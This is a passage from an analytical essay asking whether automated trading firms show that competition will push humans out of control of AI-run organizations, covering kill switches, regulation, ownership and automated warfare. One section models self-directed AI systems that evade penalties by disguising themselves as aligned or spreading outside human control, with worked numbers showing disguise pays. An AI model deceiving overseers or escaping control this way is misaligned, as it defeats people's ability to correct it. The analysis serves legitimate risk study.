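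Waiting for human approval is an exceptional handicap in races with a single winner. In London the winner typically led by 5 to 10 microseconds, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to react, at least 20,000 times as long. If an AI-run construction company spent two weeks negotiating a contract, waiting an hour for a manager's approval would lengthen the negotiation by only 0.3 percent. Trading is therefore a weak guide to whether competition will force people out of decisions in most businesses.

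The argument from trading firms is a stronger guide to activities such as automated warfare, where a slow response can be fatal. In one story in Critch's essay, two countries set their defenses to retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In another version, people decide whether to retaliate, but they rely on the same faulty system and the war still happens. Involving a person in the decision helps only if that person has time to check the system's reports.

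Some trading strategies also involve no customers, so a firm that relies on them can't lose business by being unpleasant to deal with. Customers may reward honesty and reliability, so trading firms are a weaker guide to businesses that depend on customers. They may be a better guide to an economy in which AI-run companies deal mostly with each other, though even those companies would want reliable suppliers.

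The most important limit on the comparison is that trading software is narrow. The programs in AFM's survey could send, change or cancel an order. They had no aims concerning the firm, and no means of persuading a manager to keep them running or give them more capital. Trading firms are therefore a very weak guide to what would happen with AI that understands its own position in a company. Hendrycks's argument still applies in part, because a program can become hard to switch off without having any aims. Managers may hesitate to stop a strategy that brings in half of the revenue, or to remove old code that nobody understands well enough to remove safely.

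The owners of a trading firm can usually take their money out, and in the race model they have little reason to leave it in, which limits how much the firm accumulates. The recent growth of Jane Street and Citadel Securities suggests that capital has become more valuable as firms hold larger positions for longer, so competition may favor accumulation more than it once did. But people own the capital in both firms. Kulveit and colleagues raise the possibility that some AI systems will effectively own themselves, in which case no outside owner could close them by withdrawing funds. Trading is therefore a reasonable guide to AI-run organizations only if they have owners who can withdraw their funds.

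Finally, the law requires trading firms to limit their software and be able to stop it. The rules cover every firm in a market, so none falls behind its rivals by obeying them. Kulveit and colleagues think AI systems in general face few such restrictions, so trading is a weaker guide to unregulated industries. It better supports the claim that human control can survive intense competition when every competitor has to maintain it. Firms also have their own reason to keep kill switches, which they use to limit losses.

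Rules can still favor the wrong behavior if they are easy to evade. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines this with a mathematical model in which people penalize AI systems that pursue their own aims. A strong enough penalty gives an advantage to systems that are aligned, meaning that they do what people want. But a system may instead learn to look aligned, or spread through channels that people don't control.

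A simple case with invented numbers shows why this is hard to prevent. Suppose aligned systems grow by 5 percent a year and self-directed ones by 10 percent, but people remove 20 percent of the openly self-directed systems every year. The openly self-directed systems then shrink by 12 percent a year, and aligned systems outgrow them. But self-directed systems that give up 2 percent of their numbers each year to disguise themselves grow by 7.8 percent and outgrow both. A harsher penalty doesn't affect systems that escape it, so people would have to make disguise harder, until it used up more than about 4.5 percent of those systems each year. If people later lose control over which systems spread, the openly self-directed kind grows fastest again.

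A trading program cannot make itself look harmless to a kill switch, so firms have rarely had this problem with their software. The known cases of evasion in trading involve people, such as the three Tower traders in the spoofing case. Their case fits Hendrycks's prediction about weak rules, but it is evidence more about traders and fines than about AI.

### Twenty years with owners in charge

One could also draw the opposite lesson from trading. Automated firms have competed fiercely since the early to mid-2000s, and software took over nearly every order, but it did not end up in control of a firm or its money in any of the failures and sales described earlier. People decided to sell Knight and Getco, to shut down Tyler Capital's trading and to cut Jane Street's risk. Jane Street still employed thousands of people in 2025. This is evidence against the idea that firms must give up control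 of everything to compete. People at these firms gave software the decisions they were too slow to make and kept the ones that could wait a few minutes or days.

However, the evidence comes from narrow software in a regulated industry with attentive owners. Those owners wanted trading profits and the programs produced them, so what the software did seldom conflicted with what the owners wanted. Kulveit and colleagues worry about people in general, most of whom don't own a trading firm. Even if every owner stayed in charge, an economy that no longer needed other people's work could serve those people badly.

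Owners can also each control their own firm without controlling what the firms do together. In the flash crash of May 2010, many programs stopped trading at once, each as its owner had intended. The race for speed is another example, though it developed more slowly. Any owner could have stopped buying faster equipment, but the others would have continued. Critch's essay describes a very similar process and recommends changing the conditions of competition as well as the individual competitors. Frequent batch auctions would change those conditions in trading.
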